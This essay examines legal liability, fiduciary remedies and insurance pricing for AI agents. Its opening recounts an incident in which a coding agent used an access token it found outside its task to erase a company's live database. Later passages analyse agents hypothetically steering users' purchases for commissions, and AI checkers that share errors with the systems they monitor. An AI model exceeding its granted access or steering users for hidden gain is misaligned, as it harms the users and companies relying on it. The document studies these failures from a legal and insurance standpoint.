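*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident with at least four possible culprits. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. After running into a problem with its credentials, the agent came across an access token in a file that had nothing to do with its task. The token opened PocketOS's account with a cloud provider, and the agent erased the storage volume containing the live database.

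Anthropic trained the model, Cursor turned it into an agent, the cloud provider accepted the token, and PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it. A court would normally ask whether the loss would have happened without each party's contribution. With AI agents, an expert can sometimes test this by rerunning the task and changing one contribution at a time.

Suppose an expert does this for a disputed purchase. The deployer's system prompt favours a seller that pays commission, and a search tool from another company lists that seller first. The table gives invented results for two AI agents.

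| Set-up | Agent A picks the more expensive offer | Agent B picks the more expensive offer |
|---|---|---|
| As the companies ran it | 90 of 100 runs | 90 of 100 runs |
| Without the deployer's instruction | 15 | 88 |
| With the search results in neutral order | 87 | 86 |
| With both changes | 12 | 10 |

The deployer's instruction caused agent A's steering, but for agent B either influence alone was enough to cause it, so each company could argue that its restraint would have made no difference. American tort law generally rejects that argument and treats each sufficient cause as a cause.

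The developer's part is harder to isolate. The expert can swap in another model, but it will differ in many ways besides any preference for certain sellers. A better comparison would use the same model from before the suspect training, but only the developer has that version.

Another obstacle, Haykel points out, is that the victim may share the blame. American states differ widely in how they treat shared fault. The table shows how much someone who lost $10,000 through negligence could recover, depending on their share of the fault.

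| Rule | Where it applies | 10% at fault | 50% at fault | 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | 4 states and Washington, D.C. | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault reduces the award | 12 states | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Fault of 50% or more bars the claim | 10 states | $9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 51% or more bars the claim | 23 states | $9,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

In states such as Virginia and Maryland, PocketOS might recover nothing in a negligence suit because it left the token in a file. OpenAI could argue that the Washington Post reporter whose AI agent bought the $31.43 eggs was partly at fault for logging the agent into a grocery account. Haykel fears that developers will often be able to argue that users were at least half to blame.

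### Shifting the burden of proof

Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not see who harmed them. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with a shoulder injury and could not say which doctor or nurse had caused it. California's Supreme Court required everyone who had been in charge of the patient to explain their conduct. A user harmed by an AI agent that depends on three companies is in a similar position, although the companies may never have worked together as a surgical team does.

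Haykel suggests that legislators write a comparable rule. If a user showed that the harm resulted from a departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, a court would presume the developer liable. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had complied or, where no standard existed, that it had kept reasonable safeguards. The economic argument is that the burden should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and developers control the design, training data and safety measures. The European Union's presumptions about defective software have a similar purpose.

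Haykel's presumption would help more with carelessness than with disloyalty, because a deployer can follow every published reliability method and still take commissions. Fiduciary law already has a suitable rule for disloyalty. Once a client shows that a fiduciary had a conflict of interest, the fiduciary usually has to prove that it disclosed the conflict and that the client agreed.

Other legislators have instead proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits. Haykel describes two such bills from 2025. California's SB 813 would give developers a legal defence if private bodies had certified them. The federal RISE Act would give developers immunity for errors their systems made when licensed professionals used them, provided the developers published detailed documentation. The professionals would remain fully responsible for their own advice and decisions. Either bill might improve what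 outsiders know about AI systems, but it would also prevent some of the lawsuits in which that knowledge would be useful.

### Why an AI agent is not like an employee

Vicarious liability is another way around the problem of causation. It makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment. Some scholars have proposed applying it to AI companies, especially for harms nobody could foresee. But Cheong and colleagues object that whether an act falls within that scope depends partly on the employee's personal motives, which an AI agent lacks.

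Before an employer can be held responsible, the doctrine also requires that the employee committed a wrong. Software may not meet this requirement, because a program cannot commit a legal wrong.

The version of the test in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) would work better. A drunken sailor returning to his ship turned the wheels that let water into a dry dock, which partly sank. He was not serving his employer, the government, but the court held it liable because such damage was a characteristic risk of its activity. By that reasoning, a company that sells coding agents would be liable when one misuses a password, because some agents predictably will. This is close to strict liability, so it may be clearer for legislators to adopt strict liability openly than for courts to stretch employment law.

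### What a trace can prove

A good trace establishes what the AI agent received, what it did and in what order, but it cannot establish why the agent did it. The reasoning that many models write out before they act can omit what drove the choice.

This makes written reasoning more useful to the user than to the company. If the reasoning contains the sentence "this seller pays a commission", the user can at least prove that the model had that information when it chose. But reasoning that mentions only delivery times does not prove that the commission played no part.

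A trace is also little evidence of the company's state of mind. Cheong and colleagues note that the same harmful output could come from too little testing, a known risk that the company ignored, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse. Which of these happened can determine whether a court awards punitive damages, and the evidence is in emails, test reports and minutes.

The trace may no longer exist when someone needs it. In American federal courts, a party must preserve electronic evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge may presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to keep them from the other side. A deployer that routinely deletes its traces after 30 days breaks neither rule if nobody has complained, and users can't complain about a commission they don't know about. A useful duty to keep traces therefore has to apply from the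 moment of purchase and last as long as users can sue. It should cover the model version, the system prompt, the offers that came back and the commissions in force. The drawback is that deployers would store a lot of personal information.

### Getting past the terms of service

Greenwood compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None expressly disclaimed an agency relationship with the user, but they had much the same effect. They warned that answers may be wrong, told users not to rely on them for professional advice, refused warranties, made users responsible for what they do with the output and capped the company's liability. Paying for a premium plan generally did not change this. Some business contracts are more direct, such as OpenAI's, which states that it and the customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors".

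Companies can write their terms differently. Those that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise a client's secrets might lose their legal protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court held that material a defendant had prepared with the consumer version of Claude, without a lawyer's direction, was not privileged. Greenwood concludes that companies accept limited duties when customers will not buy without them. Lawyers can insist on such duties, but individual consumers lack the bargaining power to do so.

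No court seems to have decided whether such terms can exclude an AI company's duty of loyalty. Air Canada relied on its terms in the chatbot case, but the tribunal rejected the argument because the airline had not produced the relevant part of them. Existing law suggests that the answer will depend on the kind of breach. California voids contracts that excuse someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. Its Supreme Court held in 2025 that a company cannot cap the damages for wilful injury either, but left companies free to limit liability for an ordinary breach of contract. A duty of loyalty that exists only because the company promised it, as in Greenwood's model contract, may therefore be easier to limit than one imposed by statute.

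Some statutory rights apply whatever the contract says. Greenwood highlights a provision of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system can undo the transaction if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake and the person acts promptly. This helps someone who orders ten items instead of one, but it doesn't address the hidden commission, because the user made no mistake.

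For small claims, the most damaging clause may be the one many companies use to require customers to bring disputes individually to a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about a charge of $30.22 on a supposedly free phone, and California law would have let them sue as a group. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule. A deployer with such a clause could probably stop its 2 million users from suing together.

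### Surrender of profits

When users can sue together, the fiduciary remedy of recovering the deployer's $5 commission suits them better than compensation for the $25 loss. Compensation would require each user to show that a cheaper offer existed and that they missed it because of the commission. Users can recover the commission by showing only that the deployer owed them loyalty and took the money without their informed consent. They can prove the payment from the deployer's accounts without interpreting the model.

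The English case of *Reading v. Attorney-General* (1951) shows how far the principle extends. A British army sergeant in Egypt earned about £20,000 by riding in uniform on smugglers' lorries so that the police would not search them. The army had lost nothing, but the House of Lords let the Crown keep the money because the sergeant had earned it by misusing his position.

Requiring the deployer to surrender its profits also makes a class action easier to bring. An American court will usually allow one only if the questions users share outweigh those that differ between them. Whether the deployer took commissions is a shared question, but whether a commission caused a loss has to be settled for each purchase. Users who lost nothing may still struggle in federal court, because the Supreme Court requires every claimant to have suffered a concrete harm.

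The remedy has gaps. In the example, up to $20 of each user's $25 stays with the seller, so up to $40 million cannot be recovered unless a court also holds the sellers liable for knowingly taking part. A deployer may also gain something other than money. If it used the purchases to study its competitors, a court would have to put a value on what it learned. In 2021 the FTC dealt with one such gain by making the photo app Everalbum delete the models it had trained on users' pictures.

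### What the FTC can do

An arbitration clause does not bind the FTC, and the agency does not need an injured user to come forward. It can act against deception, which includes leaving out facts that would matter to a reasonable customer. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under FTC policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury. A secret commission that costs users $50 million seems both deceptive and unfair.

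The FTC's AI cases have mostly been simpler, because the agency could compare an advertisement with the product. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer", and against Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders over promises that AI would make their customers money. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when a test found 53 per cent. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC's unfairness cases against manipulative website designs and intrusive phone apps could support action against steering, but they consider it unclear which practices would trigger it. Brinsa reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, so a company could not expect to excuse itself by blaming the software.

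The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's practice of going straight to court for repayment of unlawful gains. The FTC can still seek repayment through a slower procedure if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. DoNotPay settled with the FTC for $193,000.

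State attorneys general may pose a greater risk to the deployer. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, including the first. If a tenth of the 2 million purchases took place there, the maximum penalty would be $500 million.

### How large the sanction must be

A sanction has to be large enough to make up for the schemes that nobody discovers. Suppose one scheme in 20 is caught. The table shows how much of its $10 million the deployer can expect to keep under different remedies. The second row uses the median claim rate of 9 per cent that FTC staff found in 2019 for consumer class settlements.

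| What the deployer pays if caught | Amount | Average cost per scheme | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it must stop | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| $25 to each user who files a claim | $4.5 million | $0.2 million | $9.8 million |
| All its commissions | $10 million | $0.5 million | $9.5 million |
| $25 to every user | $50 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| A penalty of 20 times its gain | $200 million | $10 million | $0 |

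Seeking surrender of profits therefore makes a case easier to prove, but it is a poor deterrent on its own. A $200 million penalty comes to $100 per purchase, an amount the per-user fines in Senator Warner's bill could reach. If better detection brought one scheme in four to light, a $40 million penalty would be enough.

Punitive damages could also bring the total award in a private suit to $200 million, but only if users proved their losses. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If users received $50 million in compensation, $150 million in punitive damages would be three times that amount. If the court compensated only the 9 per cent who claimed, the same $150 million would be 33 times the compensation and would probably not survive an appeal.

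A regulator can also take away a company's registration, as Warner's bill would allow. For a deployer that depends on access to large shops, this could cost more than any fine. But it would also cut off users who had done nothing wrong, so the FTC might hesitate. Losing registration would matter less to a deployer with a product like Perplexity's, which works through the user's own browser and may not need the access that registration provides. A regulator is more likely to use a sanction that fits the breach, and the SEC has milder options than revocation for investment advisers. It can censure them, restrict their activities or suspend them for up to a year.

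## Whether insurers can price a breach

A deployer with a 1 in 20 chance of having to pay its users $50 million may never pay anything, so its managers can easily ignore the risk. Liability insurance replaces that uncertain bill with a regular premium. An insurer that expected to pay $2.5 million on average would charge at least that much, so the duty would become a running cost for the deployer. If the insurer charged less for safer systems, precautions would save the deployer money straight away. Insurance can also help the people harmed, because a small deployer may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes.

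To set the premium, the insurer has to estimate how often claims will arise, how much they will cost, how heavily the deployer uses its AI agents, and whether many customers could claim at once. It also has to anticipate how the deployer will behave once someone else pays for its mistakes.

### The price of one task

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a method they call trace-economic underwriting. (Underwriting means deciding whether to insure something and at what price.) They insure a single task done for a particular customer, together with its trace, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank's payment system. Their premium is

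*P* = (1 + *θ*)E[*L*] + *λ*CVaR<sub>95</sub>(*L*).

*L* is the amount the insurer pays out on the task, and E[*L*] is its average. The loading *θ* is a percentage added to that average, which can cover the insurer's expenses and profit. CVaR<sub>95</sub>, the conditional value at risk, is the average payout in the worst 5 per cent of cases. The insurer must keep money available for those cases, and *λ* determines how much it charges for doing so.

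Suppose an AI coding agent has a 0.2 per cent chance per task of causing a loss of $30,000, for which its deployer is liable. The policy has a deductible of $5,000, the part of each loss that the deployer pays itself. The insurer scales the rest by 0.8, because the trace only partly establishes that the agent caused the loss. It therefore pays ($30,000 − $5,000) × 0.8 = $20,000 per claim, and the expected claim is 0.002 × $20,000 = $40 per task. Among the worst 5 per cent of tasks, 1 in 25 leads to a claim, so CVaR<sub>95</sub> is $20,000/25 = $800. With *θ* = 0.25 and *λ* = 0.05, the premium is

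1.25 × $40 + 0.05 × $800 = $90.

The deployer still pays $10,000 of each loss, or $20 per task on average. The task is therefore worth automating only if it brings in more than $110 after other costs.

Suppose that a human review would halve the chance of a loss. The premium would fall by $45 and the deployer's own expected loss by $10, so the review would be worth up to $55 to the deployer. Under Learned Hand's formula, a court would require the review only if it cost less than the $30 of expected loss it prevents. A well-informed insurer can encourage more care than negligence law requires, because the review also reduces the insurer's expenses and the cost of its reserves.

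If the insurer does not notice the review and still charges $90, the deployer saves only $10 and will probably skip the review. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A deductible reduces it by leaving part of the loss with the deployer, but in this example a premium that falls when the deployer takes precautions reduces it much more.

Xu and colleagues estimate the chance of a claim by using fixed rules to score every step in a trace. A step scores higher if the agent can't undo it, if it affects more files or people, and if the log would clearly show that the agent caused any damage. Reading a file scores zero. In one of their examples, an AI agent repairs the way a program handles dates and then changes a live database without a trial run. The estimated chance of failure rises from about 6 per cent before the database change to 23 per cent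 after it. A contract that required human review above 15 per cent would have stopped the agent before that step.

Xu and colleagues tested their pricing on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks. A uniform premium for each product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while trace-based pricing missed it by $569. Under the uniform premium, customers with low-risk tasks overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. This would lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave and the insurer has to keep raising the price for the rest.

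The improvement from $17,700 to $569 is weak evidence about real insurance. The simulation generated the features of each task's trace from the task's true chance of failure, plus some random noise, so a method that used those features was bound to do well. The method also priced each task using that task's own trace, which an insurer quoting a price in advance would not have. On 5,000 real coding traces, the score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

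The evidence for using traces to prevent losses is somewhat better. On 1,000 real coding traces, intervening when the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced CVaR<sub>95</sub> by 72 per cent. This policy intervened in 18.8 per cent of tasks and left less risk than a simple rule that stopped every dangerous type of action, which intervened in 25.7 per cent. But rules also assigned the dollar losses in this test, because insurers have no real record of such claims. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't show that the amounts are right.

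The premium also depends heavily on *λ*. In another simulation, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 24 per cent of runs with *λ* at 0.3 and in 80 per cent with *λ* at 1. In the coding example, the premium would rise from $90 to $290 with *λ* at 0.3 and to $850 with *λ* at 1. An insurer with outside capital could charge less, but not as little as the average loss plus a small margin.

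### When one fault affects every customer

Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling many policies. If claims are independent, the average claim over thousands of policyholders is fairly predictable. This fails if the policyholders all depend on the same AI model, because one cause can then make many of them claim at once, which is called a correlated loss.

Suppose the insurer sells the coding policy to many customers, and there is also a 1 per cent chance of a common failure that adds $10,000 to the loss on every policy. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss per policy, which measures how far that average typically is from its expected value.

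| Policies sold | Independent claims only | With the common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $894 | $1,337 |
| 100 | $89 | $999 |
| 10,000 | $9 | $995 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $995 |

As the insurer sells more policies, the independent part shrinks towards zero, but the common part stays at $10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $995. Xu and colleagues prove the general result.

Raising the premium does not solve the problem. With the common failure included, the formula gives $315 per policy, so 10,000 policies bring in $3.15 million, but the insurer owes about $100 million if the failure happens. Because the formula prices each policy on its own, it gives $315 whether the 1 per cent risk strikes customers separately or all at once. The insurer therefore needs other protection, such as payout limits, exclusions or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

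The danger is realistic because three companies' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The Insurance Business article *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that an outage at one major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion.

Trout and colleagues would, for now, exclude losses that come from the underlying model, including outages and invented facts. This exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the deployer without cover for the failures it can least control. It is also hard to apply, because someone has to determine whether the model or the deployer's software caused the loss. A claims investigator could run the same prompt on the model without that software, if the developer still offers that version of the model.

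Insurers also have to decide how to count claims. Suppose an honest programming mistake makes 2 million shoppers overpay by $25 each, and the deployer has to compensate them. If each purchase is a separate claim, every loss falls below a $5,000 deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the purchases count as one claim because they share a cause, the insurer may owe almost $50 million, up to the policy's limit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies specify which shared causes, such as one faulty dataset, combine losses into a single claim.

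### Checkers that share the same errors

Checking AI agents by hand is expensive, so insurers and their customers will be tempted to have other AI systems do it. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) examines what happens when the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. The paper is about expert services such as legal advice and auditing, where clients often can't judge the work even after they receive it. A provider can reassure clients by promising to pay if the work is wrong, but the client has to prove the error to collect.

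If an error costs the client *v* and the client can prove it with probability *d*, the promised payment has to be at least *v*/*d* to make up for the loss on average. Bauer models that probability (in slightly different notation) as

*d* = *d*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *ξκ*).

Here *d*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of proving an error with an independent checker, *κ* is the share of errors that models have in common, and *ξ* measures how far the checker relies on the same model as the provider. Suppose an error costs $100,000, *d*<sub>0</sub> is 0.8 and *κ* is 0.6. With an independent checker, the provider must promise to pay $125,000. If *ξ* is 0.5, *d* falls to 0.56 and the provider must promise about $179,000.

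The provider may be unable to promise a payment that large. Some courts refuse to enforce a payment far larger than the loss, and the provider may not have the money. These two limits and the difficulty of proof are the three ceilings in the paper's title. An insurer that excludes AI from a professional's policy leaves less money available. Bauer considers six kinds of work in each of four countries. Lack of money limits payment more than the courts do in three of these 24 combinations when insurance covers AI, and in eleven when it does not.

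Those counts come from a theoretical model, and Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, assumed most of the numbers in it. One assumption is that an uninsured provider can pay 15 per cent of what an insured one can. Varying that figure from 5 to 25 per cent moves the count of eleven combinations between ten and eighteen. The evidence that models share errors is firmer. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests, compared with about a third by chance. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with a correlation of 0.84.

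Better logs would raise *d*<sub>0</sub>, but they would not help a checker notice an error that it would also make. Bauer therefore wants rules about which models may check which. An insurer could require a checker from a different developer, although Kim and colleagues found shared errors across developers too. The problem is much smaller where the check is mechanical, because establishing that a database is gone or that a seller paid a commission does not require a language model's judgment.

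### What insurers sell today

Most insured AI risk is covered by policies that companies bought for other reasons. A general liability or cyber policy that neither names nor excludes AI may cover an AI agent's mistake, even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that it made up over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

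Insurers have started to remove coverage for AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three forms available from 1 January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Its definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including AI agents as well as chatbots. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this would let the insurer refuse a claim merely because the person suing alleged that AI was involved.

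American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Approval allows insurers to use an exclusion but doesn't require them to. AIG, for example, asked for one but said it had no current plans to use it. The approval rate therefore doesn't measure how many companies have lost cover.

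Reports from the autumn suggest that the market is still changing. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as silent on AI, with no clear standard. In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most of the brokers' clients had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, made a similar point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton,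 2026).

A few companies sell cover specifically for AI, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes their different approaches. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, pays out if a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla bases its decisions partly on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and Testudo uses records of AI lawsuits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies a system before offering insurance. Many technology companies instead buy ordinary professional cover with an AI clause added, at a price based on revenue, staff numbers and past claims. Such a premium gives a deployer no reason to make its AI agent safer until someone has made a claim.

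Dedicated policies usually cap payouts at between $10 million and $50 million per customer. The total premium for such cover is "immaterial", according to Insurance Thought Leadership. More than two-thirds of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for explicit AI cover, which suggests there is demand, although buyers may not pay what they say they would.

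Deployers cannot easily pass their losses to the developer either. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that paid $60,000 in that period and lost $5 million when the model failed could recover at most $60,000, unless an exception applied.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re thinks insurers also lack suitable evidence for setting prices. Its June 2026 report, quoted by Insurance Thought Leadership, concluded that current evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". According to Global Reinsurance, most evaluations score a model's ability on fixed tasks. These scores help compare models but don't fully capture how they behave in less controlled conditions. If developers all optimise for the same tests, their models may also become more alike, which increases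 the risk that the models fail together.

An insurer needs a score that predicts how often customers will claim, how much the claims will cost and how many will arrive together. Insurance Thought Leadership reports no known public demonstration that any AI test does this. A model that scores 95 per cent on a coding test could cause one expensive accident a year or none.

### The proposed insurance stack

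In July 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed an "AI insurance stack" of eight connected services that would give insurers this evidence. They disclose that the lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, one of the standards the proposal discusses. The co-authors include people from other insurers, universities and AI developers, who do not necessarily endorse every claim.

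| Service | What it would do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Pool reports of failures and near misses | Anaesthetists' shared malpractice claims |
| Research on correlated losses | Model failures that hit many customers at once | Insurers' research on car and building safety |
| Standards | Define the minimum controls for getting insurance | Underwriters Laboratories, founded by insurers in 1894 |
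| Contract design | Agree on definitions, exclusions and what counts as one claim | Years of disputes over silent cyber coverage |
| Risk selection | Add audits and repeated tests to questionnaires | Fire-protection scores for American communities |
| Pricing | Combine test results with data on use | Nuclear premiums that vary with engineering reports |
| Monitoring | Retest systems and help customers fix faults | Cyber insurers' continuous scans |
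| Incident response and claims | Contain the damage and preserve evidence | Cyber insurers' 24-hour hotlines |

The most encouraging precedent that Trout and colleagues give is anaesthesia. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers then charged doctors who adopted those practices 15 to 25 per cent less. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues write that this work is widely regarded as a major cause of the decline, though medical technology also improved over those decades.

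Their pricing formula is simpler than that of Xu and colleagues:

*Premium* = (*severity* × *probability* × *exposure* × *system* × *sector* × *accumulation*)/(1 − *profit margin*).

Severity is the cost of a claim, probability is the chance of a claim per task, and exposure is the number of tasks. The other three terms adjust the price for the system's design, the industry and the risk of correlated losses. Suppose a financial company uses the coding agent for 1,000 tasks a year. The expected claims are $20,000 × 0.002 × 1,000 = $40,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for finance and 1.2 for correlated losses, and keeps 10 per cent of the premium as its margin, the annual premium is $64,000. Without the discount for safeguards, it would be $80,000.

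Trout and colleagues would use realistic tests of each system to estimate the probability of a failure until insurers have enough claims data. Red-teaming would help estimate how bad a failure could be. This partly answers Gallagher Re, which objects mainly to general benchmarks. Trout and colleagues agree that such benchmarks are a poor basis for pricing a specific system. But even a realistic test has to predict actual claims, and insurers can confirm that it does only after insuring enough systems.

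Competition may prevent insurers from sharing what they learn. An insurer with claims data its rivals lack can price more accurately, so it has little reason to contribute to a common database. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. They believe policies worth billions of dollars, up from $50 million today, are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. AIUC would benefit commercially if insurers believed this estimate.

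### A loss rate instead of a proof

Supporters of technical verification can point out that nearly every service in this stack requires checking the system. An insurer that demands audits, repeated tests and traces before it quotes a price is doing technical verification, mostly behavioural testing. On this view, insurance still requires verification and only changes who asks for it.

This is largely right, but an insurer needs a loss rate, not proof of safety. It can insure an AI agent that is certain to fail sometimes, as long as it knows roughly how often and at what cost. In the coding example, the premium is $45,000 multiplied by the chance of a claim. If tests show only that this chance is between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent, the premium should be between $45 and $180. The insurer can start near $180 and lower the price as evidence accumulates. A regulator that required proof of safety would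 have to keep the agent off the market in the meantime.

Moderately frequent failures are also easier to price than very rare ones because the evidence is easier to collect. At a claim rate of 0.2 per cent, 50,000 tasks produce about 100 claims, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. Confirming a failure rate below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

Insurers have priced the risks of new technologies before with little claims data. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers were remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite having very few accidents to learn from. But nuclear insurers have long relied on engineers' safety reports, so this precedent also suggests that pricing a breach may depend on technical verification.

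Cyber insurance shows the danger of relying on unchecked answers. For years, insurers asked companies whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many said yes without having set it up properly, and insurers began to verify the answers only after the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. Over about eight years that included those attacks, the quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest losses consistently paid out a share of their premiums more than 20 per cent lower than the market's. Trout and colleagues attribute part of this to better checks and advice, though those insurers may also have attracted safer customers.

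A loss rate is useful only while it stays roughly the same. If a deployer replaces its model mid-year, the insurer's estimate may become useless. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict their method to AI agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and comparable past traces. They think ordinary insurance is unsuitable for an agent that sets its own new goals. The restriction excludes some of the most autonomous systems, for which people most want an alternative to verification.

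Insurers may also struggle to get honest evidence. Insurance Thought Leadership points out that customers fear an insurer will use their data to reject a claim. Insurers may also prefer not to look for faults, because they could be liable if they found one and did nothing. When the same company tests the system and sells the insurance, its results are not independent. Trout and colleagues consider this financial stake an advantage, since an insurer that overlooks a fault has to pay for it. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to do the checking, which would address the lack of independence but not customers' reluctance to share data.

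Insurance can pass on the law's incentives to be loyal, but it can't make up for weak enforcement, because a loss rate counts claims rather than breaches. A deployer that secretly takes commissions on $450 purchases may go for years without a complaint, and its claims record will look as good as an honest competitor's. In the earlier example, the scheme costs users $50 million, but only 1 in 20 such schemes comes to light and only 9 per cent of users then claim. The insurer therefore expects to pay about $225,000, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on detecting the scheme.

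### Disloyalty that insurance should not cover

Even a well-informed insurer should not cover every breach of loyalty. Insurance works for carelessness because the deployer doesn't want the accident and still bears part of the cost. But a deployer that takes a secret commission wants the transaction to happen and keeps the proceeds.

Suppose an insurer covers the $200 million penalty that removed the expected profit from the earlier $10 million steering scheme. The insurer cannot tell which deployers steer, but it expects one in ten to do so, and each of those has a 1 in 20 chance of being penalized. The average cost per deployer is therefore 1/10 × 1/20 × $200 million = $1 million. If the insurer charges that amount, adding nothing for its expenses, a dishonest deployer pays $1 million and keeps $9 million, while honest deployers pay $1 million to insure against a penalty they don't face.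 The insurance makes steering profitable again, so more deployers may try it.

Insurance should therefore exclude secret commissions, deliberate steering and the sale of users' confidential information, covering neither the penalty nor any order to hand over the gains. American law already has similar limits. California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering losses caused by the insured's wilful act but allows them to cover negligence. In *Level 3 Communications v. Federal Insurance* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a company's insurance did not cover the return of money it had allegedly obtained by fraud.

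Other breaches of loyalty are suitable for insurance because the deployer neither intended them nor profits from them. An AI agent might reveal a user's price limit to a seller by mistake, or favour a shop that supports animal welfare because of an unnoticed effect of training. A supplier might have built a bias into the model without the deployer's knowledge. An insurer can reduce such breaches by testing the system and charging lower premiums to deployers with better safeguards.

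The deployer's knowledge should separate the two groups. If a deployer learns that its agent favours certain sellers and leaves the bias in place because it is profitable, cover should end for later purchases. An insurer could apply this rule using the deployer's test reports, emails and accounts. But under this rule, a deployer could keep its cover by never testing for bias and so never learning of it. The policy should therefore require regular tests for steering and treat a deployer that skips them as if it had known the results.

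Excluding deliberate disloyalty from coverage also leaves users uncompensated if the deployer cannot pay them. A statute could require the insurer to compensate users first and let it reclaim the money from the deployer. The insurer would then lose money only when it could not collect from the deployer, which would give it a reason to inspect the commissions of financially weak deployers before insuring them. The owners of an insolvent deployer might still keep profits they had already taken out, unless a court could recover them.

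## Whether the duties work for catastrophic harm

Fiduciary duties and duties of care both rely mainly on making a company pay after harm occurs, and that threat weakens as the harm grows. The company may be unable to pay, and money may not repair the harm. A state fund could compensate users whose deployer goes bankrupt owing $50 million, but it would struggle if an AI system had helped someone start an epidemic. Most victims would also be strangers to the user, so the user's fiduciary would owe them no loyalty.

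### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 of liability the same as one with $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

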